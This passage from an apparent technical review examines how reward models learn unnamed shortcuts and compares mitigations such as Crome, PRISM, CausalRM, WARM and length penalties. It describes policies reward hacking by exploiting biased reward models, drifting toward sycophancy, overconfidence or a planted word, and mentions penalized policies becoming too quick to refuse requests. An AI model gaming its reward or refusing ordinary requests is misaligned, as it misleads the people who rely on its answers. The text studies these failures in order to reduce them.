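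The evidence for text is much weaker. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured how differently EIIL distributed a minority group between its two environments. The difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on datasets with strong shortcuts, but was 0.8 points for the minority class in CivilComments and 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the classes in MultiNLI. They explain that the attributes defining these groups barely predict the label, so the network's outputs contain little information about them. They consider both datasets outside EVaLS's scope. Arefin and colleagues tested only images.

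Creager and colleagues used EIIL to raise worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.6% to 67.0%. But they used group labels for tuning, and Koh and colleagues had scored slightly higher by simply balancing toxic and harmless comments.

Many researchers still use group labels to choose between models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does this for every method it compares, including those that train without the labels. But group labels don't always make the choice reliable. In a test with many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that tuning for ordinary accuracy gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than tuning for worst-group accuracy.

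Without group labels, any method is also limited in what it can guarantee. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) points out that any classifier that makes mistakes has a worst-group accuracy of zero under some choice of groups, since one group could consist of all its mistakes. Worst-group accuracy is therefore informative only if someone has restricted which groups count, and a developer worried about unnamed features has little basis for doing so.

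### A text-only model as the shortcut learner

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They used three preference datasets. In VLFeedback, an AI model compared the answers. In POVID, the rejected answers were correct answers with invented details added. In RLHF-V, people had corrected a model's errors. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and tested each model on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on the three tests where the training and test data came from the same dataset, and 68.1% on the six where they came from different ones.

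Much of this gap came from shortcuts in the text. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy on the familiar tests by only 1.2 points. On POVID, a text-only reward model picked the right answer 99.5% of the time, apparently because the invented details often had nothing to do with the question. Text-only accuracy remained high on pairs balanced for length, so length was not the main explanation. On the shifted tests, the ordinary reward models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right.

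Their method trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one and multiplies the main model's loss on each pair by

L_text / (L_text + L_main),

which has the same form as the weight in learning from failure. Suppose the main model gives the preferred answer a probability of 70%. If the text-only model gives it 95%, the pair's weight is 0.13. If the text-only model gives it 10%, the weight is 0.87. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that seem to require looking at the image. After training, the developer discards the text-only model.

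Average accuracy on the six shifted tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the familiar tests fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of the reward model also improved on the shifted tests, by 6.4 and 6.8 points. The gain does not seem to depend on validation data in which the shortcut fails, because the weight has no strength parameter to tune and the researchers kept their training settings almost constant.

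The reweighted models also performed better under optimization. Li and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers on three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Reweighting improved the result in all nine combinations of training dataset and benchmark. On MM-Vet, a general test of visual understanding, answers scored 43.4 without selection. Selecting with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, a case of reward hacking, while selecting with the reweighted one raised it to 44.5.

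This is good evidence that a reward model can learn to ignore shortcuts that nobody has listed. The researchers did not have to specify POVID's irrelevant details or any other pattern in the text. But they did have to specify that the shortcuts were in the text, and the method has no direct way to find a shortcut in the images. They suggest adapting it to other shortcuts by replacing the text-only model, for example with one that sees only the background of an image, but each replacement requires a guess about where the shortcut is.

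For a reward model that judges only text, one could train the biased model on responses without their prompts. This biased model could learn to rely on length, tone or stock phrases, but not on agreement with the user. It would also learn some real signs of quality, such as clear writing, and the reweighting would reduce the influence of pairs that demonstrate them. The method worked well on images partly because most of the questions could not be answered reliably without seeing the image.

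*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) does not use a biased model. It proves that the unbiased features can be recovered if, among other conditions, every annotator's preferences depend on all of them and no spurious feature affects every annotator. Flattery that all annotators enjoy would violate the condition on spurious features.

### Inferring groups while training the policy

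Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, infer groups during reinforcement learning and leave the reward model unchanged. A classifier divides the policy's responses into two groups so that their average returns (total rewards) differ as much as possible. The policy then maximizes

average return − β · (variance of the groups' average returns),

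where β sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier and the policy take turns updating. The method also multiplies the KL penalty by the probability that a response belongs to the higher-reward group, so the policy has more freedom to change where its rewards are low.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and compared it with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with an ordinary KL penalty. Human judges preferred the new model's responses to harmful prompts in 38.7% of comparisons and PPO's in 25.8%, with the rest tied. The figures were 28.5% and 10.8% for helpfulness, and 37.1% and 20.2% for summaries. GPT-4 also rated the model well on prompts from other datasets. When the researchers removed the group penalty but kept the flexible KL penalty, the advantage on harmful prompts almost disappeared, so most of it came from the grouping.

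These gains are real but are weak evidence about whether the policy avoids shortcuts. The groups differ in how much reward they receive, and the reward model may be wrong about both. If it overvalues length, the policy could equalize the groups by writing longer responses to the prompts where its rewards were low, and relaxing the KL penalty on those prompts would make this easier. Zheng and colleagues report that their model's rewards are roughly normally distributed while PPO's have a long tail, which they take as a sign that their model is not exploiting shortcuts. But the same reward model produced those scores, so a shortcut that raised all of them evenly would not create a tail.

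## Crome and training on named qualities instead of named shortcuts

Developers cannot list every shortcut, but they may be able to list what makes an answer good. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a training method based on this idea. The paper makes the most direct claim that a reward model can learn to ignore unnamed features, because the researchers create the extra training data without specifying any shortcut. Preference pairs alone are not enough to determine which features should count, so Crome gets that information from a second language model, called the oracle. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, later published a revised version under the same title at the ICLR conference (2026), which adds many experiments and drops a theorem that had supported the method.

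### From a list of qualities to a training set

Crome starts from an ordinary preference dataset, UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs. The oracle, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads each question with its two answers and names five qualities that matter for judging a response. In one example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the oracle lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

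The oracle then rewrites the answers one quality at a time, improving the rejected answer and worsening the preferred one. It is told to leave everything else unchanged. To lower accuracy in the global warming example, it replaced the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with a claim that they make the sky brighter. Each answer and its rewrite form a new training pair, with the better version marked as preferred. A further prompt is used to check whether the rewrite changed only the intended quality. In this example, the more concise version of the rejected answer failed the check.

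The other kind of extra pair is meant to remove shortcuts. Crome takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, two summaries of a play from 1621 become answers to a question about computer cables. Neither summary answers the new question, so a difference in length, tone or format should not make one better than the other. Crome can label the pair a tie without anyone having to identify which of these features differ.

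These steps create about 20 new pairs for each original one. The researchers keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, which leaves a training set about 3.5 times the original size. Training then minimizes

−Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) − (λ/2) · Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The first sum covers the original and rewritten pairs, and the second covers the ties. Δ is the difference between the two scores in a tie, and λ is the weight of the ties, which was 1 in the experiments. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. In both versions of the paper, the second term has the opposite sign, which would reward unequal scores and is presumably a misprint.

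### Results on RewardBench and reWordBench

RewardBench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers to chat, safety and reasoning questions. reWordBench alters the same questions and answers in ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes are mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or a random web address. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos and paraphrases. A third group targets one kind of question, for instance by renaming the variables in a program. The reWordBench data had not been released, so the Crome team rebuilt the benchmark from its description.

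They compared Crome with plain training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs in which an answer to the question is preferred to an answer to some other question. All the models in the table started from Gemma-2-9B, and the figures are accuracy in percent. A pairwise model reads both answers together and picks one, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each answer separately.

| Method | RewardBench, pairwise | RewardBench, Bradley-Terry | reWordBench, pairwise | reWordBench, Bradley-Terry | Held-out UltraFeedback, pairwise |
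|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81.2 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 83.5 | 64.7 | 65.7 | 75.2 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 85.5 | 72.7 | 69.8 | 74.0 |

Crome was the worst of the three methods by a small margin on held-out pairs from its own training data, so a developer choosing among them by that measure would have rejected it. IRM had the same problem on Colored MNIST. Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench was 5.3 points for pairwise models but only 2.0 for Bradley-Terry models.

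The pairwise Crome model beat RRM on 21 of the 23 changes in reWordBench, but its gains were uneven. It gained between 24 and 51 points on three kinds of jailbreak prompt (text designed to get around a model's safety training) and on a swap of answer formats in arithmetic problems. These four changes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the net improvement, and the median gain was 5.6 points. Crome did 31 points worse than RRM when the winning and losing programs each had the other pasted after them.

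The jailbreak results may have more to do with judging harmful requests than with ignoring shortcuts, since Crome also led RRM by 12 points on RewardBench's ordinary safety questions. Srivastava and colleagues also measured the relative drop in accuracy from RewardBench to reWordBench, which separates robustness from general accuracy. Pairwise models dropped 21.8% with plain training, 21.5% with RRM and 19.8% with Crome. Crome therefore improved invariance, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

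Crome's advantage over RRM also depends on the data and the oracle. With 20,000 prompts from Skywork, a stronger preference dataset, Crome led RRM by 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.9 on reWordBench. With a weaker oracle, Gemma-3-27B, Crome still scored 85.2% on RewardBench and beat RRM on 18 of the 23 changes, but its lead on reWordBench fell from about 8 points to 3.

In a sample of 50 questions, the two oracles agreed on an average of 3.5 to 3.7 of the five qualities per question, so what Crome treats as quality depends partly on which model writes the list. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the lists with five features that are often spurious, such as emoji and length, so the content of the lists matters. The finished reward model scored 87.9%, compared with 85.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash used directly as a judge, so Crome does more than copy the oracle's verdicts. However, Gemini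 judged without a list of qualities in that comparison.

### A bonus that the tie labels miss

A reward model can satisfy every one of Crome's tie labels and still rely on a shortcut. Suppose its score is

relevance × (quality + 1.5 × bullets),

where relevance is 1 for an answer to the question asked and 0 for an answer to an unrelated one, and bullets is 1 if the answer uses bullet points. Answer A has a quality of 3 and no bullet points, and answer B has a quality of 2 and uses them. On an unrelated question both score 0, which is a perfect tie. On their own question B scores 3.5 and A scores 3, so the reward model picks the worse answer. Adding more ties would not help, because every tie uses an unrelated question.

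Srivastava and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that the ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query". A network could easily learn such a rule, since it has to recognize relevance anyway.

The rewritten pairs only partly fix this. If the oracle corrects an error but keeps the bullet points, both versions get the same bonus for them, so the bonus cancels out when the two are compared. Training on the pair teaches the reward model to value accuracy but gives no direct evidence against the bonus.

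In the earlier example of 10,000 pooled pairs, plain training gave the more correct response a bonus of 1.10 points and the longer response 1.73. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 rewritten pairs in which both versions are equally long and the more correct one always wins. The best-fitting bonuses become about 2.6 for correctness and 2.8 for length. The longer response still scores higher whenever the two features conflict, but its lead shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.2.

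The length bonus grows because the reward model still has to fit the original pairs, in which the longer response won 85% of the time but was more correct only 67.5% of the time. Even if the model were certain that the longer response wins whenever it is more correct, it would have to give the longer response at least a 54% chance in the remaining pairs to match the 85% win rate. No number of such rewrites could make it favor the shorter response in those pairs.

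That case is pessimistic because it gives length its own relation to the annotators' choices. If a reward model favored length only because it measured accuracy badly, rewrites that taught it to measure accuracy better would make length less useful for predicting those choices.

One variant addresses the bullet-point problem directly. The oracle rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one's qualities but keeps the rejected answer's style. The rewritten and preferred answers are then treated as a tie on their own question. Relevance is 1 and quality is equal, so the scores can tie only if the bonus is zero. The table shows by how many percentage points each variant beat RRM with pairwise models.

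| Extra training pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites only | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Rewrites and ties on unrelated questions (standard Crome) | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Rewrites and ties between paraphrases | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Rewrites and ties between answers matched for quality | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Rewrites and both unrelated and matched ties | 4.6 | 11.3 |

Ties on unrelated questions raised accuracy on RewardBench, mainly on its harder chat questions, but slightly lowered it on reWordBench, which tests robustness. Matched ties did best on reWordBench, as the example would predict. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that ties significantly improve robustness, but their results support this only for matched ties, not for the standard ties on unrelated questions. They prefer ties on unrelated questions partly because the oracle cannot match two answers exactly, and a "tie" between unequal answers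 would teach the reward model to ignore a real difference.

Crome did very well on a test of length bias. On RewardBench questions where the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, it was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for plain training. But length was not really an unnamed feature. The 2026 version prints ten of Gemini's lists of five qualities, and conciseness appears in three of them, as well as in the global warming example. When the oracle makes an answer more concise and the shorter version becomes the winner, the pair directly trains the reward model against favoring length.

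The oracle can also introduce a shortcut. One of the printed lists includes "clarity and structure". An oracle that associates structure with bullet points might add them to improve an answer, and the resulting pair would train the reward model to score answers with bullet points higher.

### The recovery theorem and its assumptions

The theorem in the 2025 version concerns an idealized case. Srivastava and colleagues describe each answer by k good qualities and ℓ spurious features, each of which is either +1 or −1. The true reward depends only on the qualities and on products of two qualities, and most of its coefficients are zero. The learned reward may use any quality or spurious feature and any product of two. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the rewrites:

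- No spurious feature is an effect of a good quality, so changing a quality never changes a spurious feature.
- Every rewrite is an ideal counterfactual. It reverses one quality and keeps all the others, and everything that does not depend on that quality, as they were.

Suppose a learner sees m such rewrites, together with the exact change in true reward that each one causes. Among all the coefficients that fit these changes, it chooses the set with the smallest total absolute size. According to the theorem, with high probability,

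‖θ̂ − θ‖₂ ≤ c · ‖θ_rest‖₁ · (4/k + √(8 · log(k + ℓ)/m)),

where θ contains the true coefficients, θ̂ the learned ones, and c is a constant. θ_rest contains the true coefficients that remain after setting aside the largest ones, whose number is a fixed fraction of k. If nothing remains, the learner recovers the true reward exactly. The number of spurious features enters only through a logarithm, so a very large number of unnamed shortcuts would do little damage.

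The argument relies on the cancellation described above. If a rewrite leaves the bullet points alone, a bonus for them cancels out of the difference between the two scores. But then the rewrites contain no information about the bonus. The learner in the theorem sets the bonus to zero only because it picks the smallest coefficients that fit. A neural network has no such rule, and it also trains on the original pairs, where the bonus helps.

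The proof appears to have a gap. It requires the features to be almost uncorrelated across the rewrites. The stated reason is that each rewrite changes only one of the k qualities, so most products of two features are zero. But the variance of each feature shrinks by the same factor, so the correlations need not be small.

The assumption about spurious features is also doubtful for real text, since a clearer or more complete explanation is often longer. If the improved version is longer, training on the rewritten pair rewards length as well as clarity. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that some spurious features vary with the qualities and are very hard to separate from them. They rely on the ties to correct this.

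In the 2026 version, the difference in length between winner and loser clustered more tightly around zero in the rewritten pairs than in the original ones, and improving an answer did not make it noticeably more sycophantic. These checks are reassuring, but researchers can run such checks only on features they have thought of. That version describes its causal model as conceptual and leaves formal guarantees of invariance to future work.

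### Policies optimized against Crome

Because RewardBench and reWordBench use fixed responses, Srivastava and colleagues also used each pairwise reward model to choose the best of N new answers from Gemma-2-9B, and GPT-4 judged the choices. With 32 answers per prompt, Crome's choice beat plain training's choice in 44.8% of comparisons and lost in 21.9%. With four answers, it won 28.1% and lost 13.9%. Excluding ties, Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons in both cases. A larger N makes it more likely that some answer exploits a rare error in the reward model, so a model that resists rare shortcuts might have been expected to win a larger share with 32 answers than with four.

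The results for harmful requests show that Crome's errors can still be exploited. The answer Crome chose was harmful in 32.2% of cases when it had two answers per request to choose from, and in 39.4% when it had 32. This was a smaller rise than with plain training, where the share went from 32.8% to 42.1%.

The 2026 version adds an experiment that trains policies. In each of three rounds, the reward model ranked the policy's own answers, and the researchers trained the policy on the best and worst. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, the length-adjusted win rate was 59.9% with Crome, 56.2% with RRM and 52.4% with plain training. Crome improved the quality of the answers but made them only 4% shorter than plain training did. ODIN, a method that gives length its own component in the reward model, cut the average length by almost half, but its adjusted win rate was 41.5%.

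### What other methods need to know in advance

RRM assumes only that answers to other questions are worse, so it needs no list of qualities or shortcuts. Its extra pairs keep an answer from winning on style alone, but they don't show which of two relevant answers is more accurate. Even the reward model with the bullet-point bonus would rank all of these pairs correctly. When Srivastava and colleagues gave RRM 50% more examples of the same kind, to match the resources used for Crome's rewrites, its RewardBench score stayed at about 82.5%.

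PRISM, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, takes the opposite approach from Crome and requires a list of shortcuts. It treats each shortcut as a kind of transformation, such as making a response longer or changing its tone, to which the reward should be indifferent. Since nobody can apply every such transformation, PRISM measures the features instead. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, for example, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair is

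−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − λ₁ · K) + λ₂ · Σ_j corr(r, Φ_j)²,

where Φ_j is the j-th listed feature and the correlation is taken over a batch of responses. K is close to 1 if the two responses have similar values on the listed features and close to 0 if they differ greatly. PRISM therefore demands a larger margin on pairs that the listed shortcuts cannot decide. Since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, this changes the required margin by at most 0.1 points, and the penalty on correlations may well do most of the work.

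With Llama-3 8B, PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 83.6% for plain training, and on another benchmark its scores barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy. This is good evidence that one method can suppress several named shortcuts at once. But zero correlation is the wrong target for a partly informative feature, as length often is. The features that Ye and colleagues penalize also include creativity and helpfulness, which most users want a reward model to value.

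Yang and colleagues' CausalRM needs only the preference pairs. It divides a language model's internal representation of a response into two parts, and the reward depends only on the first. A second predictor is trained to identify the preferred response from the other part, while the network is trained to make this impossible. Together, the two parts must contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation. A penalty limits how much information each part holds.

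Yang and colleagues call the first part causal and the second non-causal, but the training objective separates features by whether they predict the label. Suppose the more flattering response wins 60% of pairs. If the network stores flattery in the second part, the predictor there can use it, so training pushes it out. In the first part, flattery improves the predictions, so training favors keeping it there, where it affects the reward. The limit on information might remove flattery if it predicts preferences only weakly, but it could also remove a quality that predicts them weakly. Yang and colleagues report less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. The method may work well for features that add little to the predictions, but it cannot identify a strongly predictive shortcut.

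Two older methods also need no list of shortcuts. InfoRM compresses the reward model's representation to keep mainly what helps predict preferences, and it has the same weakness. WARM trains several reward models from the same starting point with different settings and averages their weights. Averaging can cancel errors that only one model makes, but not a shortcut that they all learned.

| Method | What the developer must supply besides preference pairs | Shortcut it would probably miss |
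|---|---|---|
| RRM | Answers to other questions, assumed to be worse | One that only affects comparisons between relevant answers |
| Crome | An oracle that can list good qualities and edit them one at a time | One that the oracle shares, or that its edits never separate from quality |
| PRISM | A list of shortcuts and a way to measure each | Any that is not on the list |
| CausalRM and InfoRM | Nothing | One that predicts preferences well |
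| WARM | Nothing | One that every copy of the reward model learns |

### A planted bias that goes with quality

In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee built a case in which a shortcut and real quality almost always occur together. They trained a language model so that, on certain prompts, about half its answers were helpful and safe and kept mentioning "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't contain the word. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In 41.2% of pairs only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did.

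When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But a reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of such comparisons. Reinforcement learning then increased the share of the policy's answers containing the word from 19% to 100%.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with InfoRM, WARM and RRM. All three gave higher rewards to answers containing the word. With WARM, the share of answers containing the word again reached 100%. It peaked at 59% with InfoRM and 67% with RRM, but quality also improved less with these two. Their policies won at most 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting policy, while WARM's policy won more than 90%.

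Some of this increase would occur even with a perfect reward model, since the answers containing the word were better. Best-of-N sampling with four outside reward models that did not favor the word also selected answers containing it more often as N grew. A cleaner test used language models for which the word was unrelated to answer quality. Training them against a biased reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 10.0% to 21.4% in one case and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. Hahm and colleagues ran this test only with ordinary reward models, so it is less certain how much InfoRM, WARM and RRM had learned the shortcut itself.

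Crome was not among the reward models they tested, and it might do better. An oracle could improve a poor answer without adding "AI", and worsen a good answer without removing the word. The training data would then include good answers that lack the word and bad answers that contain it. Quality alone explains nearly all of GPT-4.1's rankings, so if a reward model learned to measure quality from these rewrites, also using the word would barely improve its predictions of those rankings. This would work less well if the annotators liked the planted feature for its own sake.

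## What happened when a length penalty was added to a reward model

Developers who cannot make a reward model ignore every shortcut can still correct the ones people have noticed, usually one at a time and often starting with length. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty and found that the policy became more confident and less accurate. They call this reward bias substitution, where correcting one bias shifts optimization onto another feature.

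### Penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it. For each response of n tokens, the policy received

r(x, y) − λ · n/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. The researchers trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

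They then gave the policies general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
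| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

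Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed about the same after training without a penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one falling from 72% to 65%.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lost accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points, and higher confidence accounts for the other 4. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain because the interval at λ = 8 is wide. Each policy answered 1,000 questions, so that width must come mainly from differences between the four training runs.

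Even without a penalty, the policy did not exploit length much. Responses grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped them at 256 tokens during training. The weaker penalty brought length back to roughly its starting point, with no clear loss of accuracy. The stronger one pushed length well below the starting point and clearly did harm. A developer who set the penalty just high enough to undo the growth might therefore have done little damage.

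The experiment covers one reward model, one starting policy and one set of prompts. The researchers did not check whether the penalized policies declined to answer more often, which would also lower accuracy, though they consider this unlikely. In earlier work they cite, a similar penalty had a different side effect. The policies became too quick to refuse requests, and their win rate still declined late in training. That work gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often penalized and unpenalized policies refused.

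### How a length penalty can raise confidence

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty rewards the policy for dropping phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". Reward models tend to penalize these phrases even without a length penalty. When Fein and colleagues added such a phrase to correct answers, five reward models became 22.6% less accurate on average at scoring those answers above wrong ones. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared identical responses with high or low confidence scores attached, and every reward model it tested favored high confidence.

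This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, since removing the hedge from a correct answer doesn't make it wrong. Lamparth and colleagues also did not directly measure whether the reward model's bias toward confidence was driving the policy's behavior.

A small example shows how confidence can rise even if the reward for it stays the same. Suppose a reward model gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence. In the starting policy's responses, both features are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Longer responses contain more hedging, so the correlation between the two features is −0.5. With β at 1, the formula for the best policy implies that each feature's average moves by its own bonus plus the other bonus times the correlation:

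- With both bonuses, length averages 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and confidence also averages 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- Without the length bonus, length averages 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and confidence averages 1 + 0 = 1.

Confidence doubles because the length bonus had favored long, hedged responses, which partly cancelled the confidence bonus.

Quality can fall in the same way. Suppose the reward model also rewards accuracy, which has a correlation of 0.3 with length and none with confidence. Length has no value of its own here, but removing the length bonus still lowers average accuracy by 0.3, because the bonus favored longer responses, which tend to be more accurate. If the developer replaced the bonus with a penalty of one point, confidence would average 1.5, and average accuracy would be 0.6 lower than with the bonus.

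Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors had been judged in the wrong by other users. After adjusting for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic responses. The penalty in the GRPO experiment had no significant effect on sycophancy, but that experiment measured it differently, by testing whether the policy gave in when a user questioned its answer.

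### Four outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimized against the original reward with one optimized against the corrected reward. They check whether average true quality changes, and whether the average of any other feature on a list of spurious features changes.

| True quality | No other listed feature changes | Another listed feature changes |
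|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The policies trained with λ = 8 show harmful substitution if TriviaQA accuracy represents true quality and confidence is on the list. The substitution would be neutral if MMLU represented true quality instead.

Under these definitions, any change in a listed feature counts, even an improvement. A length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic and better overall would be a contaminated success.

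Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carries real information about quality. A weaker correction would improve quality only in the first case, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying several strengths to find out which cause applies.

### Theorem 3.9 and four starting policies

Developers usually check a correction on the audit distribution, such as the fixed prompts and responses of RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues state in Theorem 3.9 that no score computed on that distribution can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every audited response.

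The proof varies only the starting policy. The reward is the sum of three features, called length, confidence and accuracy. True quality is accuracy alone, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the audit data, the three features are uncorrelated. The four starting policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their responses. As in the earlier example, removing the length bonus changes the average of each other feature by the negative of its correlation with length.

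| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the original proof, length and confidence correlate at +0.5 in the two middle rows, so confidence falls there, but the outcomes are the same.

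The audited responses, their scores and their true quality are the same in all four rows, so any benchmark result is the same too. The proof is simple because the audit data contain no information about the starting policy. This limits leaderboards, which rate a reward model without information about which policy a developer will train with it.

The proof does not apply if the audit consists of the starting policy's own responses. A developer who knows β could then weight each response by exp(r/β), as the formula for the best policy does, and estimate all the changes without training anything. But these estimates are unreliable when the optimized policy favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

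Benchmarks that record only which response scores higher also don't measure the spread of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. Corrections usually change the spread, so they can change the policy's behavior even if ranking accuracy stays the same.

Audit scores can still be informative in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, then optimized policies against them. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with the outcome at 0.75 under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning with PPO. A benchmark can evidently help a developer choose between more and less accurate reward models. But these models differed in label noise, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a benchmark can detect a failed correction.

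### Theorem 3.10 and the list it requires

Measuring the responses that the policies produce is enough to tell the outcomes apart (Theorem 3.10). The developer optimizes one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected reward, samples responses from both, and compares their averages for true quality and each listed feature. The proof is immediate because the outcomes are defined by these same averages.

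The theorem's guarantee covers only the spurious features on a list given in advance. If the researchers had tracked only length and sycophancy in the GRPO experiment and measured quality with MMLU, the policies trained with λ = 8 would have seemed harmless. Their responses were shorter, they did as well on MMLU, and they were not significantly more sycophantic.

A list of measured features cannot include one that nobody has named. If a correction leads the policy to overuse a phrase that nobody is tracking, researchers can mistake a contaminated success for a real one, or a harmful substitution for overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise researchers to claim only "no substitution within the measured panel".

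Measuring true quality provides some protection even without a list of misleading features. If the phrase makes responses worse, average quality falls, and the developer learns that the correction failed, though not why. But the quality of open-ended work is hard to measure, and a judge who shares the reward model's bias toward the phrase will miss the decline.

The comparison also uses only averages. A correction that makes a policy more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones could leave average confidence unchanged.

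Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two starting policies from different model families, using best-of-N sampling or a short reinforcement learning run. They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Tracking more features leaves fewer unchecked, but a developer cannot know how many remain. Correcting several features at once does not avoid the problem either, because a reward model's scores can be unaffected by all of them on the audit distribution and still rise with some of them on the optimized policy's responses.

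### Two published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing length corrections under best-of-N sampling. The first, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), estimates the average score of responses at each length and subtracts it. It needs no retraining and can process 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor, but it assumes that true quality does not depend on length. The paper reported an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models, and higher length-adjusted win rates for policies trained with the corrected scores. The second, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal features. Fein and Lamparth worked on both the paper that introduced this correction and the later test of it.

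A small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt from AlpacaEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each of five reward models then picked one response per prompt, once with the corrections applied and once without.

On AlpacaEval, calibration raised the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.103 to 0.116 among responses to the same prompt, which are the only responses that best-of-N sampling compares. Calibration appeared to work very well when the researchers pooled the responses to all prompts, because the average size of the correlation then fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

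A correction can produce this pattern if some prompts call for longer answers and those answers also score higher. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 120 tokens that both score 1, and another has responses of 300 and 320 tokens that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but across all four responses the score rises by about 0.01 points per token. Subtracting that trend puts the longer response to each prompt about 0.2 points behind the shorter one, creating a bias against length that did not exist before.

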